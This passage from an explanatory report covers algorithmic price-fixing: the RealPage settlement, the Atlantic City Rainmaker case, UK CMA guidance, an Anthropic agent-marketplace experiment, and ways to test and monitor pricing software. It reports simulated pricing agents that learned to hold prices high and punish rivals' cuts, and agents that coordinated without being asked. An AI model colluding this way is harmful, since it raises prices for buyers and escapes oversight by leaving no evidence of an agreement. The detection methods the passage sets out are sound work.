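Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the government's settlement a sham. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The simulations partly support his objection, because their agents reached high prices without seeing rivals' private data. A ban on nonpublic data would not have stopped them. But without an agreement, their conduct would probably not count as price-fixing in law.

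### Hotel rooms in Atlantic City

*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit on 29 July 2026, concerns a similar arrangement. Hotel guests sued Cendyn, which supplies the pricing software Rainmaker, and several Atlantic City casino-hotels that used it. They allege that the hotels continuously sent Rainmaker private data on prices and occupancy, and that it used the combined data to recommend a rate to each hotel. The hotels could change the rate, but the guests say the hotels accepted it 90 per cent of the time and that Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode it.

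The lower court had dismissed the case. A hub-and-spoke price-fixing conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub and the hotels are the spokes, also requires a rim, which is an agreement among the hotels. The lower court found that the complaint did not plausibly describe one. The Third Circuit disagreed and sent the case back. It took the allegations as true, as courts must at this stage, and made no finding about how Rainmaker works or whether the hotels colluded. The guests will have to meet a higher standard of proof later.

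Similar prices alone would not have been enough, because competitors may follow one another's prices without agreeing to. The court also looked for what lawyers call plus factors, such as a motive to conspire and conduct that makes no sense for a hotel acting alone. The guests argue that a casino-hotel with empty rooms should cut its rates, because more guests also means more gamblers. The hotels allegedly kept their rates high while occupancy fell. The court wrote that this supports an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

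The simulations suggest some possible explanations for the hotels' high prices. Like the agents that Tran and Yu trained against a copying rival, the hotels' software may simply have learned not to try price cuts. Software that maximised room revenue and ignored gambling revenue would also charge more than was best for the hotel as a whole. The guests' lawyers can now seek evidence about which explanation is right. An expert with access to Rainmaker could run it twice on the same day's records, once with the other hotels' private data and once without. If the recommended rates barely differed between the two runs, the pooled data would be an unlikely cause of the high prices.

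The complaint alleges that the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them, but US consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent over the same period. The hotels' combined room revenue rose by about 22 per cent between 2017 and 2019, but one of them, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018 and may account for part of the increase. Neither fact rules out collusion, but both are reasons for a before-and-after comparison to include similar hotels that did not use the software.

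Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas casino-hotels, which also involved Cendyn. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant factor in such cases. The two rulings therefore conflict partly because of what the guests alleged.

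### Why an agreement is easier to prove than learning

The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies only where there is some form of agreement. When firms share a supplier, there is plenty of evidence that might reveal an agreement. Each firm has signed a contract and sent data, and its managers may have attended the supplier's meetings or read its advertising. The Justice Department's statement quotes RealPage and landlords as saying that "a rising tide rises [sic] all ships". In the Atlantic City case, the guests cite a Cendyn executive who encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

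Sellers whose agents learn separately may leave no evidence of an agreement. If two retailers buy different software and each program learns to match the other's price cuts, forcing one program to cut its price could show that they enforce a high price. But the Third Circuit notes that sellers in a concentrated market may keep prices high without any agreement, because each can see that a cut would be matched. A test that clearly shows enforcement can therefore still do little to prove an illegal agreement.

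British law has a similar gap, although the CMA can also use the market investigations mentioned earlier. In its statement of March 2026, it distinguishes four situations:

- Firms agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. This is plainly illegal.
- Rivals exchange sensitive information through a shared supplier or data hub. This can be illegal even without an explicit agreement to coordinate.
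- Each firm uses software that reacts predictably to the others. The ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only if this amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice.
- Advanced AI systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate although nobody intended it. The CMA treats this as a possibility and says that researchers have reached no overall consensus.

The statement is guidance and does not decide any case. It says using AI to set prices is not inherently a problem, but warns firms that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information. Suppliers can be liable too. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, and its leniency policy now covers firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These incentives work best when someone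 knows about an arrangement, so they are less likely to expose software that learned to collude without anyone noticing.

### Agents trading real goods

There is still little evidence about how LLM agents behave in real markets. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude agents represented 69 of the company's employees for a week in an online market for the employees' belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents bargained in ordinary language without checking with the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods.

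Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned some people a weaker model. Across the four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Customer complaints may therefore be a poor way to detect harmful pricing.

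Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that sellers with such agents had set. But in the pricing simulations, a sentence or two in the prompt changed the outcome. The two kinds of market are too different to tell which result is more typical.

Project Deal did not test for collusion. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The goods were mostly one-off personal items, so no group of sellers offered the same product week after week, and there was no competitive price to compare the agents' prices with. Good behaviour in such a setting is weak evidence of what agents would do under commercial pressure. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) also describes agents outside markets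 that coordinated without being asked to.

### Releasing the software in stages

A firm can learn more from its own release than outsiders can from price records, because it knows where and when it switched on the software. A retailer with 200 local markets could start with 20 chosen at random, add more every few months, and keep some on the old pricing method throughout. Random selection solves the problem that Assad and colleagues worked around by using the brands' decisions. The cost is the profit the retailer gives up by delaying software that may be better for reasons other than coordination.

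The German results show how such a release could give false reassurance. Margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software. If the retailer is the first in its markets to adopt, prices may stay level in every stage and rise only when a rival adopts too. The retailer should therefore keep its comparison markets while rivals are still changing their software, and watch rivals for the signs of automation that Assad and colleagues used.

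### Small price cuts in matched markets

Staged release shows whether prices rise, but not how rivals would respond to a price cut. To find that out, the retailer can compare similar markets, as Tran and Yu suggest. It randomly picks one market from each matched pair, cuts its price there for a week, and compares what rivals do in the two markets.

Suppose a rival that only maximises current profit would follow 40 per cent of a price cut, while an enforcer would match all of it. If the retailer cuts its price by 5 per cent, the profit-maximiser should cut by 2 per cent and the enforcer by 5 per cent. Suppose also that rivals' weekly price changes in matched markets typically differ by 4 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The retailer would then need about 15 pairs of markets to have a four in five chance of telling the two kinds of rival apart. If it cut its price by only 1 per cent,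 it would need about 350 pairs.

Small price cuts can therefore cost more in total than larger ones. If each market has weekly sales of $10,000 and a cut brings in no extra customers, 15 cuts of 5 per cent cost $7,500, while the 350 cuts of 1 per cent needed to get the same information cost $35,000. However, larger cuts are more likely to start a price war that outlasts the test.

Testing in real markets also has problems that a simulated copy avoids. A national chain may respond to a cut in one town by lowering its prices everywhere. The rival's price would then fall in both markets of the pair, and the test would show no response. The 40 per cent benchmark also depends on demand, which a real retailer has to estimate. A full match would still be informative, but a rival that followed 60 per cent of the cut might be enforcing a high price or just responding to its own customers.

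### The legal risk of experimenting on customers

Temporary price cuts benefit the customers who receive them. Others pay the normal price for the same product, which may seem unfair and could raise questions under consumer law, especially if the retailer chooses individual customers instead of whole markets. Testing how rivals respond to price increases is riskier. Customers pay more during the test, and rivals may take the increase as an invitation to raise their own prices. If the retailer wrote down that it expected them to follow, a court might read the test plan as part of a scheme.

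A retailer should not arrange such tests with its rivals. Two firms that agree when each will cut its price have made an agreement about prices, even if their purpose is to look for collusion. Sharing the results through their software supplier would create the kind of data hub that the CMA warns about. A regulator could coordinate the tests instead and state in advance what kinds of experiment it will accept.

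A retailer that tests its own agent and finds it matching every price cut can no longer claim ignorance. Some firms may prefer not to test for that reason, so a voluntary system would tend to attract the firms with the least to hide. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving some protection to firms that promptly report a bad result and fix the software.

### Keeping records that a tester can replay

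For each price, the retailer should store the model version, the full prompt, the data the model received, the price it recommended and any change a manager made. A tester can use these records to recreate the situation and change one input, such as a rival's last price. The managers' changes also show what share of recommendations the firm accepts, which can become evidence, as it did in the Atlantic City case.

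A retailer that reprices 10,000 products every hour makes 240,000 decisions a day. At 10 kilobytes each, the records take up less than a terabyte a year, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Keeping the model available is harder if an outside developer hosts it, because the developer may withdraw that version before anyone asks to test it. The records may also help people who sue the retailer, so the retailer has a reason to keep as few as possible.

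The RealPage settlement offers a model for making records compulsory. RealPage must give the Justice Department documents on how its software is trained and sets prices, and must let the government inspect its code. A monitor will report on the company's compliance for three years, and its chief lawyer must certify it every year. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, also places duties on users of the software by barring Willow Bridge from agreeing with competing landlords on which pricing software to use. If Willow Bridge buys from a supplier other than RealPage, it generally must obtain a certificate that the product meets the settlement's rules. These rules mostly concern private data and product features, so the certificate is not evidence that the software won't learn to collude from public prices.

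### Data that only a regulator or platform can combine

No single retailer can see the pattern that mattered in Germany, because it depends on when each competitor adopted its pricing software. Assad and colleagues had competing stations' prices, which a German government unit collects and publishes, but they had to infer which stations had adopted the software. A regulator could ask every firm in a concentrated market which pricing product it uses and since when. Answering would take firms little work, and the regulator would learn whether margins rise only when rivals share a supplier.

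An online marketplace has much of the data, including sales that sellers do not reveal to one another. It could run price-cut tests across many sellers by paying for small discounts itself. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, so it is not a neutral monitor. A regulator has no such interest, though it would need legal power to collect the data and staff who can analyse it.

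Whoever combines the data must keep current figures away from the sellers. Publishing every firm's prices and software in real time would help researchers but also make it easier for rivals to notice and punish a price cut. A regulator could use current data itself and publish only older or aggregated figures.

The requirements should also depend on how many buyers the software could affect. A single shop could reasonably keep its decision records and report which product it uses. A supplier whose software sets prices for most sellers in a market can spread the cost of price-cut tests over many customers, and its mistakes would harm far more buyers.
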